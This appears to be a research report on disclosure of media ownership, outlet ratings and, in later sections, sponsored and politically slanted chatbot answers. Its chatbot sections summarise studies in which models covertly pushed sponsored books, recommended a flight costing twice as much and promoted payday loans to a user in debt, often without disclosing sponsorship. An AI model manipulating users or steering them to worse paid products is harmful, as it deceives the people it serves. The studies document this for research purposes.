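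A country's reputation is sometimes a reasonable guide to its media. Canada's public broadcaster, the CBC, has editorial independence, so readers who trust it more after seeing "Canada" may be judging it correctly. But reputation is weak evidence about any single article. In 2022, an article in Sixth Tone, a state-owned magazine in Shanghai, triggered Twitter's warning even though it criticised the government's lockdown policies in the city of Jilin. A reader who dismissed it as Chinese propaganda because of the warning would have been wrong.

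## Media ownership registers and ratings of news outlets

Most readers have heard of the owner named in a state-media label, but the companies and individuals that own most news outlets are much less familiar to their audiences. Even so, the European Union now requires outlets to disclose their owners and each member state to collect the names in a national database. Other projects rate the outlet instead, for example by scoring its reliability or placing it on the political spectrum.

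### What outlets must disclose

The EU's rules on owners are in Article 6 of the European Media Freedom Act, a regulation that has mostly applied since 8 August 2025. Coimisiún na Meán's *Media service provider reporting obligations*, a guide from the Irish media regulator, lists what outlets must keep up to date and make easy for their audiences to find:

- their legal name and contact details
- any direct or indirect owner whose shareholding allows influence over operations and strategy, including a state or public body
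- their beneficial owners, meaning the people who ultimately own or control the company
- the total they receive each year from state advertising, and from advertising by public authorities or entities outside the EU

The third item makes it harder for owners to hide behind a holding company with a bland name, as sponsors of political advertisements often do. The fourth is of limited use because outlets have to publish an amount but not its share of their income. A sum of €200,000 would be trivial for a national broadcaster but could keep a local weekly in business. Twitter's label on NPR also didn't show the share of income involved.

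Article 6 also leaves out most private money. Borges, a researcher at the Centre for Media Pluralism and Media Freedom (CMPF) in Florence, cites a warning that information about public funding alone could give a very distorted picture of an outlet's finances. Readers could find out if a soft-drink manufacturer owned a large part of a newspaper, but the newspaper wouldn't have to disclose that it depended on the manufacturer's advertising.

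It is also unsettled where the information must appear. The regulation's preamble says that people should have it "at the time they view, listen to or read media content". MediaLaws' *How to interpret the duties of media service providers* concludes that outlets must supply it alongside the news, but notes that neither the European Commission nor the board of national regulators had issued guidance. An outlet could put the owner's name next to each article or on a page linked from the footer. Most participants in an eye-tracking study did not look at a disclaimer on the advertisement itself, so a footer link would probably reach very few people.

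Privacy law complicates the duty to name beneficial owners. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a rule in anti-money-laundering law that gave the general public access to information on companies' beneficial owners, holding that such access could interfere with the rights to privacy and data protection. According to the preamble to the Media Freedom Act, the benefits of knowing who owns the media clearly outweigh any interference with these rights, but Borges still sees a risk to future enforcement.

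### Ireland's database and progress elsewhere

Irish outlets have had to publish this information since August 2025 under an EU regulation that applies without a national law. The state has a separate duty to create the database, which Ireland chose to do through the Media Regulation Bill. According to Davis and Lynch's (2026) briefing for the Irish parliament, *Media Regulation Bill 2026*, the bill makes Coimisiún na Meán, the media regulator, responsible for the database and transfers the assessment of media mergers to it from a government minister.

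Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, already runs two databases that it developed with Dublin City University, according to its *Media ownership databases*. The new database must add income from state advertising and from countries outside the EU. The government's 2025 outline of the bill would also require outlets to notify the regulator whenever they publish or update their information, so that staff don't have to check every outlet's website for changes.

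The government published the bill in February 2026. In *How the Media Regulation Bill will change Ireland’s media merger regime* (2026), the law firm Matheson thought it might take effect around the third quarter. In June, however, eight legislative stages remained, according to the Law Society Gazette's *Public authorities must broaden ad spend under act* (2026). AdWorld.ie's *CCA Calls for Flexibility on State Advertising* (2026) reported that the bill was still before the Dáil, the lower house, on 18 November. The EU's deadline had passed 15 months earlier.

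Other countries have also been slow. According to MediaLaws, only ten of the 27 member states had laws requiring all types of media to disclose their owners when CMPF collected data for its 2025 monitor. In France, campaign groups went to court over the government's failure to act. The Council of State replied in March 2026 that it could not compel France to implement the regulation, according to CMPF's *Annex MPM 2026 on EMFA Article 22* (2026). A Civil Liberties Union for Europe report, summarised by Brooks (2026), found that the new rules had a negligible effect in 2025 because implementation was slow and often superficial, and that opaque ownership remained common across the EU.

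### Who uses an ownership register

An ownership register can help only readers who wonder who owns an outlet, know that the register exists and search it. Coimisiún na Meán's page about its databases gives no visitor numbers from which to estimate how many people do this.

The European Media Ownership Monitor, which the European Commission has funded since 2021, maps the ownership of leading news media in all 27 EU member states. Nordicom's *New database maps media ownership in the EU* (2026) reports that users can trace an outlet from its ultimate owners to its key decision-makers. According to NordMedia Network's *Who Owns Europe’s Media?*, anyone can use the public version, but the full version is for registered users with a "legitimate interest", such as journalists, policymakers and members of civil society organisations. The project's creators seem to have had these groups in mind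 when designing it.

The regulation is also meant to serve specialists. MediaLaws distinguishes between "downwards" transparency, which serves the public, and "upwards" transparency, which serves regulators and governments. Outlets publish notices for their audiences, while the national databases mainly serve the authorities. A database with few visitors could therefore still serve its purpose if they included the regulator and a few reporters.

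### Teaching readers about media ownership

Knowing about owners may not change how people judge the news. Ashley, Poepsel and Willis (2010), in *Media Literacy and News Credibility*, tested this on 80 undergraduates in a journalism course. Half the test materials began with about 800 words on the advantages and disadvantages of corporate media ownership, and the other half with nature poems of the same length. All the students then read four news stories, from ABC, MSNBC, the *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times*, and answered 18 questions about the credibility of each.

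Students who had read about ownership were modestly more critical of the stories' general accuracy and more likely to find them superficial. They did not differ significantly from the other students in how truthful or complete they thought the stories were.

With about 40 students in each group, the sample is too small to support much. An experiment of this size would fail about three times in four to detect an effect as small as the average effect of sponsorship labels on credibility. The researchers also grouped the 18 questions into four scales only after analysing the answers, and their reported p-value for completeness matches a one-sided test, which makes it easier for a result in the expected direction to count as significant. Ashley and colleagues suggest that the text may simply have prompted students to be critical. The journalism students also probably knew more about media companies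 than most readers do.

The design also limits what the experiment can show about disclosure. The text discussed corporate ownership in general, and the stories did not name their outlets, so students had no reason to doubt one story more than another because of its owner. A useful ownership disclosure would make readers more careful about particular stories, such as a newspaper's coverage of its owner's other businesses. The experiments on state-media labels were much larger and named the owner, but Americans probably have stronger opinions about the Chinese government than about a private media company.

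### Disclosing the politics of a newsroom

An outlet could also disclose its journalists' political views. Petrova (2025), in *A newsroom's political makeup affects public trust, study finds*, describes three online experiments by DuBosar, Hmielowski and Rasul, published as *In Diversity We Trust?*. Participants read a short description of a news outlet and saw a graphic of its staff's politics. They then rated how much they trusted the outlet and said whether they would use or avoid it.

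The first experiment used a real programme, *The National Desk*. Some participants learned that its newsroom was evenly split, mostly liberal or mostly conservative, while others learned nothing about its politics. The second replaced ideology with party affiliation and added a newsroom made up mostly of independents. The third repeated the second with an invented outlet, the Independent News Network, to check that opinions of the real programme had not caused the results.

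All three produced the same pattern. Democrats and Republicans trusted a newsroom much less when the other side dominated it, but they trusted one dominated by their own side no more than a balanced one. They also trusted a balanced newsroom no more than one that disclosed nothing.

These results give outlets little reason to volunteer the information. A one-sided newsroom would lose trust among its opponents without gaining any among its supporters, and a balanced one would gain nothing. Participants did not treat silence as suspicious, perhaps because news organisations rarely publish such figures and readers do not expect them to. If audiences were suspicious of silence, balanced outlets would benefit from disclosing and the rest would come under pressure to follow. Voters did punish secrecy about campaign donors, but only after a transparency group drew attention to it with a grade.

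The reactions were also poorly suited to calibrating trust. Conservative and liberal newsrooms can both overlook stories or arguments, yet participants discounted only the newsroom they disagreed with. People who use a disclosure only against their opponents remain as exposed as before to slant from their own side. The experiments could not show whether the graphic would still matter to someone judging an article, because participants never read any of the outlet's journalism.

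### Outlet names and left-right ratings

Many readers associate well-known outlets with a political side, so an outlet's name can work as an informal ideology disclosure. Gallup/Knight Foundation's *An Online Experimental Platform to Assess Trust in the Media* (2018) tested the effect of names with recent articles from seven outlets, from Media Matters and Vox on the left to Breitbart on the right. Gallup invited 25,000 members of its panel to rate the articles' trustworthiness from 1 to 5, and 3,432 did so. It randomized whether they saw the outlet's name and whether they saw the article's picture.

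Showing the name lowered the average rating slightly, from 3.22 to 3.08 for articles without pictures, because much larger changes in opposite directions partly cancelled out. The table gives average ratings for these articles.

| Outlet | Democrats, name hidden | Democrats, name shown | Republicans, name hidden | Republicans, name shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* | 3.86 | 4.30 | 2.86 | 2.16 |
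| Associated Press | 3.93 | 4.22 | 3.02 | 2.58 |
| Fox News | 3.26 | 2.10 | 3.31 | 3.95 |
| Breitbart | 2.70 | 1.22 | 2.83 | 3.63 |

Democrats and Republicans gave Fox News articles almost the same rating when the outlet's name was missing, but their ratings differed by 1.85 points when it was shown. Unlike the participants in the newsroom experiments, they also trusted their own side's outlets more when they saw the name. This may be because a familiar name reminds people of years of reading or watching the outlet, while a graphic about the staff doesn't show the quality of their work.

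The figures need some caution because participants chose which articles to rate. A Democrat who opened an article despite the Fox News name may have differed from one who opened it without knowing the source. Also, one average elsewhere in the results is 0.86, below the bottom of the scale, so some figures must be adjusted estimates or mistakes. Among articles with pictures, Republicans' ratings of the Associated Press and Breitbart barely changed when the outlet's name appeared. The pattern for Fox News and the *New York Times* held in both versions.

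Knowing an outlet's name can also help people judge accuracy. In *Testing The Effect of Information on Discerning the Veracity of News*, Aslett, Godel and colleagues (2021) asked 7,274 people to evaluate popular articles within about two days of publication. Some saw the article as it appeared on the outlet's website, and others saw only plain text. Seeing the source made people more likely to believe articles from mainstream outlets and less likely to believe those from low-quality ones. The website's design may have contributed, since people can also be wary of a site that looks amateurish.

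In a second study, the same researchers encouraged half of 3,006 participants to search online for more information about an article. Searching increased belief in false or misleading articles about as much as it increased belief in true ones. Telling readers to look up an outlet themselves is therefore a risky substitute for showing them the relevant facts.

Companies such as AllSides rate outlets on a scale from left to right. Such a rating would probably add little to what American readers already believe about an outlet as familiar as Fox News. It could matter more for an unfamiliar outlet. The closest evidence for that case is the newsroom experiment with the invented network. If readers reacted to a rating as they did to that newsroom's politics, the rating would reduce trust among the outlet's opponents and do little to raise it among its supporters.

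### NewsGuard ratings in people's browsers

A reliability rating helps readers more directly, because they don't have to work out what an outlet's owner or political leaning implies. NewsGuard's browser extension puts a coloured shield next to links in search results and social media feeds, green for reliable sources and red for unreliable ones. Outlets with different political leanings can get the same colour. In 2020, CNN and Fox News were both green, while the right-wing Gateway Pundit and the left-wing Daily Kos were both red. Users can click on a shield to read the reasons for the rating.

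*News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality* (Aslett, Guess and colleagues, 2022) tested the extension on Americans during their normal browsing. The researchers surveyed 3,862 people in late May and early June 2020 and offered a randomly chosen group an incentive to install the extension. About three weeks later, 3,337 of them took a second survey. The researchers also had website visit records for 968 people. Of those offered the incentive, 95% had the extension running at the start, and 80% had it running at both checks.

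On average, the shields had no detectable effect on people's visits to reliable or unreliable sites, their trust in the media, or their belief in popular false claims about Covid-19 and the Black Lives Matter movement. The study was large enough to detect effects of about 0.07 standard deviations on attitudes and 0.09 on browsing. Some people removed the extension, so the effect on those who kept it could be a little larger, but dividing by 80% to adjust for this would raise an effect of 0.08 only to 0.10. Nieman Lab quotes Aslett as saying that the team had "expected optimistically" that the ratings would help.

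Most participants had little to learn from the shields. More than 65% of those with browsing records had visited no unreliable news sites in the two to three weeks before the experiment. The news they read averaged 87.6 on NewsGuard's 100-point reliability scale, where 60 or above counts as reliable. For these readers, the extension mostly placed green shields beside outlets they already used. It therefore failed at the novelty step of the warning chain, even though it showed a simple verdict where people chose what to read.

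The tenth of participants with the least reliable news diets may have changed. Their average score rose by 5.4% while the extension was free, and by 8.6% in the two weeks after 1 July, when NewsGuard started charging and the shields disappeared. Aslett and colleagues suggest that people had gradually learned which sources to avoid. NewsGuard emphasises this result in its own account of the study.

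The evidence for that improvement is weak. It comes from about 97 people, a tenth of the 968, divided between those who were offered the incentive and those who were not. The researchers had not planned the analysis and ran it after finding no average effect. With ten groups examined separately, one can easily show a difference by chance. The researchers found no improvement among older people, Republicans or people with poor digital skills, all of whom they had expected to see more unreliable news. Still, if the shields helped anyone, it would most likely be people who regularly saw red ones.

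### Disclosure that works without readers

Defenders of ownership registers can accept that few readers will open one. Borges argues that the information lets journalists, researchers and civil society groups monitor conflicts of interest and abuses of power. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE) likewise wants to bring ownership structures "to the awareness of the public and regulatory authorities". On this view, a reporter who discovers that a construction company owns a newspaper campaigning for a new motorway can inform far more people than the register does. An owner who expects such a story might also leave the editors alone.

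Research on political money gives only weak support to the part of this argument that depends on journalists. Reporters made limited use of public records, and an article naming an attack group's donors had no apparent effect. A journalist's story still has to pass through most of the warning chain before it can change anyone's mind. NewsGuard is also an intermediary, with experts who research outlets for users, but the average user's reading habits stayed the same even when its ratings appeared on the screen.

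Regulators can act on ownership information even if it doesn't persuade readers. Under the Irish bill, the body that keeps the ownership database would also assess media mergers. Merging companies already have to notify the authorities, so the database would mainly add information about the rest of the market, such as whether a buyer already has an indirect stake in a competitor.

A government can reward friendly newspapers with advertising and withdraw it from critical ones. Under the Irish bill, public bodies would have to publish each year how much they spend on advertising with each outlet, according to the Law Society Gazette. Outlets already have to publish the total they receive. Officials could compare the two figures to find missing payments, and researchers could test whether favourable coverage attracts more money. Most readers would do neither, but they would still benefit if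 public bodies then spread their advertising more fairly.

Ireland shows how slowly this can work. Davis and Lynch note that CMPF had warned in its monitor for a decade that the allocation of state advertising lacked transparency. The problem remained in the monitor's 2025 results. CMPF had also rated the concentration of the Irish media market as high-risk in every edition. The specialists who publicised these problems had no power to make anyone respond. The current bill came only after an EU regulation required action, and the warnings may have contributed to it.

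Owners may also be harder to influence than the restaurants and advisers that improved their conduct under disclosure. A newspaper can't easily replace its owner, and the owner may value political influence more than the trust of readers who check who owns the paper. Disclosure is more likely to change smaller decisions, such as whether to accept advertising from a foreign government.

Intermediaries matter most when they can make a decision themselves. A merger authority can block a purchase, and an advertiser can stop buying space. Similarly, a school system or hospital could consult a register of owners and sponsors before buying an AI assistant for thousands of people. Those users would benefit from the disclosure without reading it if the buyer cared about the sponsor's influence and had an acceptable alternative.

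## Sponsored recommendations in chatbots

Companies now sell advertising in AI assistants, so researchers can study sponsorship in chatbots directly. Much depends on whether a payment affects the answer itself or only what appears next to it.

### Where the advertisements appear

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. By 21 October, ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The same source puts ChatGPT's audience at over 1.2 billion people a week. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) states that only people on the free plan and the low-cost Go plan see ads. Free users can opt out if they accept fewer daily messages, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT*.

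The standard advertisement is a labelled box below the answer. An OpenAI help page says that the advertising system is separate from the chat model and that advertisers cannot "shape, rank, or alter" responses. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that a dedicated language model interprets what the user wants over several messages, runs an auction and places the advertisement. OpenAI is also testing advertisements that appear while ChatGPT generates an image. *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (Schoon, 2026) reports that the company is testing them while ChatGPT processes a prompt as well.

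*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) compares the official policies of six companies as of May 2026.

| Assistant | What the company says about advertising |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Labelled advertisements below the answer, with no influence on it |
| Microsoft Copilot | Advertisements below the answer, with a sentence explaining their connection to the conversation |
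| Google AI Overviews | Advertisements above, below and, in some countries, within the AI summary |
| Meta AI | No disclosed paid placement in chats, but chats may help to target advertisements on Meta's other platforms |
| Perplexity | Product listings in which advertisers cannot buy a place |
| Claude (Anthropic) | No advertisements and no advertiser influence on answers |

Google's format comes closest to mixing advertisements with the answer. *Ads In Google AI Answers Concentrate In Apparel & Electronics* (Southern, 2026) reports that clothing and electronics had the highest concentration of advertisements in Google's AI answers, based on data on five shopping categories for the 2026 holiday season.

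Qiu and Mei know of no publicly documented product that auctions space inside the generated text, but their conclusion rests on what companies choose to publish, and outsiders can't easily check it. OpenAI's *Expanding access to AI with ChatGPT Ads* reports that the company's measures of trust "remained strong" as advertising expanded. One would expect that result if advertisers had no influence on the answers, or if they had influence and nobody noticed.

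### Why a box is easier to label than an answer

When an ad appears in a separate, labeled box, users can see exactly which words and pictures someone paid for. But if a payment influences the chatbot's answer itself, there may be no particular sentence to label.

*Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles* (Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues, 2026) describes two types of auction that researchers have proposed for chatbots. In one, advertisers bid for a place in the answer, such as a paragraph, which a company could still label as an ad. In the other, bids change the probabilities the model uses to choose each word or part of a word.

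Suppose a user asks where to stay in Lisbon, and the model would normally recommend one hotel chain in 5% of its answers. The chain's bid raises that to 20%. It also makes "comfortable" a little more likely and "overpriced" a little less likely in descriptions of the chain. The payment may have affected every sentence, so an accurate label would have to cover the whole answer, and the user still wouldn't know what had changed.

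Qiu and Mei define commercial influence as the probability that the assistant recommends a product when someone has intervened on the product's behalf, minus the probability without the intervention. In the Lisbon example, the difference is 15 percentage points. A user who sees one answer can't observe either probability. An auditor could estimate both by running the system many times with and without the payment, but only if the company gave the auditor access to both versions.

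The same paper distinguishes four levels of influence, each harder to detect than the last. An advertiser can pay to have a product mentioned, to have a topic framed favourably, to redirect what the user does next, or to shape the user's preferences over the long term. Existing labels suit product mentions, but they are less suited to a favourable account of cruise holidays that names no company whose claims the reader could discount.

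Companies could place advertisements inside a chatbot's answer and still keep them clearly separate from the rest of the text. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the model first write an answer without advertising. The system would then insert advertisers' prewritten messages between paragraphs, so the company could screen each message in advance and mark where it begins and ends. The researchers also surveyed 48 people in April 2025, before ChatGPT had advertisements. Only 4.2% found advertisements in chatbot answers acceptable, while 64.6% found them unacceptable. More than a third raised concerns about trust and objectivity, including the fear that hidden advertisements would bias their choices.

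*Ads that Talk Back* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that instructing models to include advertisements lowered their scores on certain benchmarks by only about 2%, so users are unlikely to notice the advertising through a drop in quality. Qiu and Mei cite this and other research as evidence that people often miss advertisements in answers and can find those answers at least as helpful as ones without advertising.

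Software may detect advertisements in chatbot answers better than people do. Heineking and colleagues trained detectors on a collection of about 45,000 chatbot answers, including 14,000 with an advertisement inserted by a model. Detectors that located the advertisement within the text were very effective, and mostly remained so when the researchers changed the advertising style to evade them. Simpler detectors that could run on a user's device performed poorly after these changes. All the detectors looked for promoted products or services, so they might miss a paid change in framing.

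### The book-choice experiment

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested what happens when a chatbot promotes sponsored products in its own words. In early 2026 they asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 well-liked recent titles. Participants expected to receive the book they chose.

The researchers made one in five of the displayed books "sponsored" at random. Sponsored books were therefore as good as the others on average, and people choosing at random would pick one 20% of the time. Participants used one of five versions of the shop:

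- Search with placement: a conventional search page listed sponsored books first, without a label.
- Chat with placement: a chatbot showed five books at a time, with the sponsored one first, and gave all of them their standard descriptions.
- Chat with persuasion: the chatbot had instructions to push the sponsored book strongly and never mention the sponsorship.
- Labelled persuasion: the chatbot pushed just as hard, but participants read a warning that it would promote some products, and the word "Sponsored" appeared beside them.
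- Concealed persuasion: the chatbot had instructions to push the sponsored book without arousing suspicion.

Each chat participant talked to one of five leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Afterwards, participants could keep their book or take $1 instead. The researchers then told them which books were sponsored and what the experiment was about, and let them choose again.

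| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Reported noticing bias | Detection score | Kept the book over $1 | Change after learning the truth (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search with placement | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | 33.1% | −1.2 |
| Chat with placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% | 30.3% | −3.2 |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% | 37.6% | −5.2 |
| Labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% | 38.7% | −5.0 |
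| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 38.2% | −5.2 |

Putting sponsored books first had little effect on the search page or in the chat. The share of people who chose a sponsored book more than doubled when the chatbot was told to persuade them. The five models did not differ significantly.

The models almost always praised sponsored books, often linked them to the participant's tastes, and wrote 67 more words about them on average. They also described the other books flatly or with caveats. Participants were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the model did more to play down the alternatives. The study did not randomly assign these tactics, so they may not have caused the choices. But if they did, labelling only the sponsored book missed much of the steering, which was in the descriptions of the other books.

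### Whether the label failed

The share of participants choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower with the warning and labels, but this difference could be due to chance. After a correction for the study's many comparisons, the plausible range runs from a fall of 15.2 points to a rise of 3.8.

Salvi and colleagues chose their sample size to detect effects of about 10 points, so they could easily have missed a smaller one. If labels reduce sponsored choices by 5.7 points, an experiment like this would find a statistically significant effect only about one time in seven. The researchers also collected the data for labelled persuasion about two weeks after those for ordinary persuasion, which makes this comparison a little weaker than one between groups tested at the same time.

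The warning and labels did not cancel the effect of the persuasion. Persuasion added 34.4 percentage points to the share of people choosing sponsored books in the chat, and the warning and labels removed about a sixth of that increase. Even the largest plausible reduction would have been less than half.

The effect may be small because participants read and understood the label but decided that sponsorship was no reason to reject a good book. Someone who asks for a thriller and gets five popular ones loses little by taking the sponsored one, and in this experiment it cost nothing extra. People in all five groups were about equally confident that their book suited them, and equally likely to keep it.

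But the persuasion still led about a third of people to choose a sponsored book that they would probably have passed over if the chatbot had only listed it first. The keep-or-cash decision is also a crude test of whether they chose well, since most people in every group preferred $1 to a book that cost $7.40 on average.

A better test would make the sponsored product measurably worse. The investment experiment by Greubel and colleagues did this with index funds, and disclosing the bank's interest still didn't protect people from the worse fund. Equal quality may partly explain why labels had only a weak effect for books, but it can't explain the result for funds.

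The detection results make the label look less effective than it was. Salvi and colleagues asked participants whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations and, if so, which books the chatbot had favoured. The detection score is the share of those picks that were actually sponsored, and participants who reported no bias scored zero. In the labelled group, 39.9% reported bias and their picks were 87.3% correct, giving an overall score of about 35%.

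The other 60% may have missed the labels, or they may have seen them but not considered an openly sponsored recommendation biased. The researchers did not ask whether people remembered the word "Sponsored", so the score doesn't show how many noticed the labels. They suspect that many people noticed the label but didn't connect it to the chatbot's arguments, which would be a failure at the last step of the warning chain.

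The results after the debriefing support their suspicion. People in the labelled group already knew that the chatbot would promote some of the books, so the debriefing should have surprised them less than the others. Yet the share keeping their book fell by 5.0 percentage points, almost exactly as much as in the two persuasion groups without labels. The debriefing described the experiment as a study of manipulation, which was much closer to an intent disclosure than the label "Sponsored". The numbers are small, however. In the labelled group, 23 of the 155 people who had kept their book switched to the dollar, and three people switched the other way.

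The share of people the chatbot led to a sponsored book was 14.8 percentage points higher when its persuasion was labelled than when it was concealed, probably because a chatbot that has to avoid suspicion can't push as hard. A company interested only in sales would therefore do better with an openly pushy, labelled assistant than with a discreet, unlabelled one. It could comply at little cost with a law that required labels but did not limit persuasion.

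ChatGPT currently shows a labelled box below an answer that the sponsor has not influenced, and none of the experiment's five versions matches this format. The closest, the chat with placement, had little effect on people's choices even without a label. The experiment is better evidence of what would happen if companies let sponsors influence the answer and relied on their current labels.

### Models that recommend the dearer flight

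In the book experiment, the sponsored product was no worse than the others. Wu and colleagues tested whether 23 models would promote a sponsored product that was clearly worse for the user. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) reports a replication of their study.

In one experiment, 23 models each played a booking assistant for a travel website, with a system prompt that mentioned a sponsorship agreement with three airlines. A user wanted to fly to Mumbai, and the model saw two flights with comparable schedules, a sponsored one priced at $1,200 to $1,500 and an unsponsored one at $500 to $700. Most of the models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time.

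Maier and colleagues repeated the test on ten models with downloadable weights and two older OpenAI models, running 100 trials on each. The downloadable models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials on average, ranging from 17% to 81%. The OpenAI models did so in 53.0%.

In a second test, the user asked for the cheaper airline by name. The ten models still brought up the sponsored flight in 42% of replies, and 72% of those replies didn't clearly disclose the sponsorship. An operator that wants users to know about a sponsor therefore can't rely on the model to mention it. In the book experiment, the shop's software added the label automatically.

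The worst results involved payday loans, which are small loans at very high interest. Assistants instructed to promote payday lenders talked to a user in financial distress. The OpenAI models promoted such a loan in all 200 trials, and the other ten models did so in 958 of 1,000. The researchers counted any reply that contained a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan". This would include warnings against these loans, but they checked a sample by hand and put the overcount below 2%.

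These rates depend heavily on technical details. In the researchers' first attempt, the model judging the replies had too little room to finish, and the share of sponsored recommendations appeared to be only 4.7%. GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight 45% of the time, down from about 71% in the original study, perhaps because OpenAI had updated the model in the meantime. The tests show that models will follow an operator's commercial instructions at the user's expense, but they don't measure how many operators give such instructions.

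When the user's message asked for a neutral comparison table first, the share of sponsored flight recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% for the ten models and from 53.0% to zero for the OpenAI models. The request was about 30 tokens (words or parts of words) long. It probably works because a table puts the two prices side by side, and the model then has to justify recommending a flight that costs twice as much.

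The request would be less useful for choosing a novel, because users can't settle that choice by comparing columns in a table. It also can't help if the operator shows the model only sponsored options. Someone in debt who gets a table of three payday lenders still won't learn about a credit union. Maier and colleagues doubt that better-informed users or price comparison sites could solve the loan problem, and they see safety training of the models as the only remedy.

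The researchers wrote the request themselves, so the results don't show how many users would think of it. A disclosure could help by telling people what to do. For example, a notice might read, "Airlines pay this service. Ask for a table of all flights by price." The "Sponsored" label in the book experiment didn't tell people how to protect themselves.

### What users assume about commercial steering

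A disclosure adds little if users already assume that the assistant favours whoever pays for it. For *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people at a London university while they used Copilot in Microsoft's web browser to look up the health effects of a cooking ingredient and plan a day out.

Many participants suspected that websites might pay to appear among Copilot's links, as they do in Google's search results, and associated such payments with less honest answers. But when interviewers asked why Copilot had linked to Microsoft's own pages, many assumed that Microsoft had programmed it to do so and saw little wrong with that; one called it "just basic business".

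Microsoft can profit from clicks on its own pages much as it can from clicks on advertisements, so the difference in attitude is hard to justify. Participants may have felt that Microsoft's interest was obvious, while a sponsor's was hidden. Yet knowing about an interest protects people only if they give the answer less weight because of it, and these participants seemed more inclined to excuse the bias than to correct for it. A funder disclosure naming Microsoft would have told them nothing new, and a "Sponsored" label wouldn't have appeared because no outside company had paid.

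Links also reassured people regardless of where they led. Most participants felt that having a citation was enough and did not open it. One participant asked about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme, opened the cited link, and found a page about how to talk to people in distress, from a training course with "thyme" in its name. An assistant that cites its sponsor's website could therefore gain credibility from the link, even though the link is evidence of the sponsor's influence.

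The sample was small, mostly female and drawn from one university, and the interviewers' questions may have prompted some of the suspicion. But participants tended to become suspicious when a result seemed out of place and they couldn't explain it. Suspicion of that kind is a poor defence against a chatbot that matches the sponsored product to what the user has just asked for. In the book experiment, only 14.6% of people noticed any bias when the chatbot tried to hide it, hardly more than the 11.7% who reported bias on the ordinary search page.

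## Telling users that a chatbot or its owner has a political leaning

Labelling the chatbot's sponsored books had at most a modest effect on what people chose. Warnings that a chatbot leans towards the other political party have had a clearer effect, but they are harder to word truthfully because different ways of measuring a chatbot's politics give different results.

### A warning that ChatGPT favours the other party

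DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, ran a preregistered experiment on 2,144 Americans in December 2025 and January 2026. Each participant held at least one of six beliefs that conflict with the consensus among academic economists, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves, that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing, or that every job an immigrant takes is one fewer for a US citizen. The researchers told ChatGPT to be as persuasive as possible without making anything up, and it tried to talk each participant out of one such belief over three rounds of conversation.

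Before the conversation, participants saw one of four screens, chosen at random. The table shows how much their agreement with the mistaken belief then fell, on a scale from 0 to 4.

| Group | What the screen said | Fall in agreement | Persuasion lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Please wait | 1.20 | – |
| General caution | No AI system is perfectly neutral, so treat its answers as a tool and not as the final word | About the same as control | None detected |
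| Mild party warning | ChatGPT's training data may tilt its answers towards the other party's views | 0.93 | 23% |
| Strong party warning | The same claim in firmer words, plus facts about the head of the company | 0.86 | 28% |

The researchers wrote different party warnings for Republicans and Democrats. Republicans read that ChatGPT had learned from a lot of left-leaning material, such as mainstream news and academic sources, while Democrats read that it had learned from a lot of right-leaning material, such as cable news and posts on X. The strong warning also described OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Republicans read that Altman had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler and had given $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden, and they saw a photograph of him with Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic Speaker of the House. Democrats read that Altman had donated $1 million to Trump's inaugural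 fund and saw a photograph of the two men together.

The strong warning reduced ChatGPT's persuasive power by an estimated 16% to 40%. It also made complete changes of mind less common. In the control group, 34.4% dropped the belief or switched to the economists' position, compared with 22.1% of those who saw the strong warning.

By the economists' standard, the warning left people worse informed. About 12 of every 100 people who saw it kept a misconception they would otherwise have given up. Some of the economists' positions involve judgement as well as fact, such as the statement that government deficits are "not necessarily a problem". The warning contained nothing to help participants tell a good argument from a bad one, so if ChatGPT had been defending the misconceptions, the same wariness would probably have protected people from error.

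The warnings also worked regardless of which way ChatGPT leaned. It can't have favoured each party over the other overall, yet the effects on Democrats and Republicans did not differ significantly. After the experiment, the researchers told participants that research on the direction of such biases was still inconclusive.

### Why trust barely moved

General trust in AI chatbots fell by only d = 0.10 after the strong warning, half the conventional threshold for a small effect. Participants' ratings of how persuasive ChatGPT had been fell more (d = 0.31), as did their willingness to use it again to challenge their opinions (d = 0.20). A survey that measured only trust would therefore have suggested that the warning had almost no effect. By contrast, disclosure by human advisers had reduced trust but increased compliance.

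The trust question was about chatbots in general and their reliability "on topics you care about". Someone could reasonably discount ChatGPT's views on tax while still trusting its recipes. The conversations suggest that people resisted the arguments and did not simply lose faith in the technology. After the strong warning, participants wrote more and argued back more, and there was little sign that they dismissed ChatGPT or stopped making an effort. The theory of persuasion knowledge predicts this kind of counterarguing.

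The general caution also mentioned bias but had no such effect. It did not indicate which way to correct for the bias, and it gave participants no reason to think the bias worked against them.

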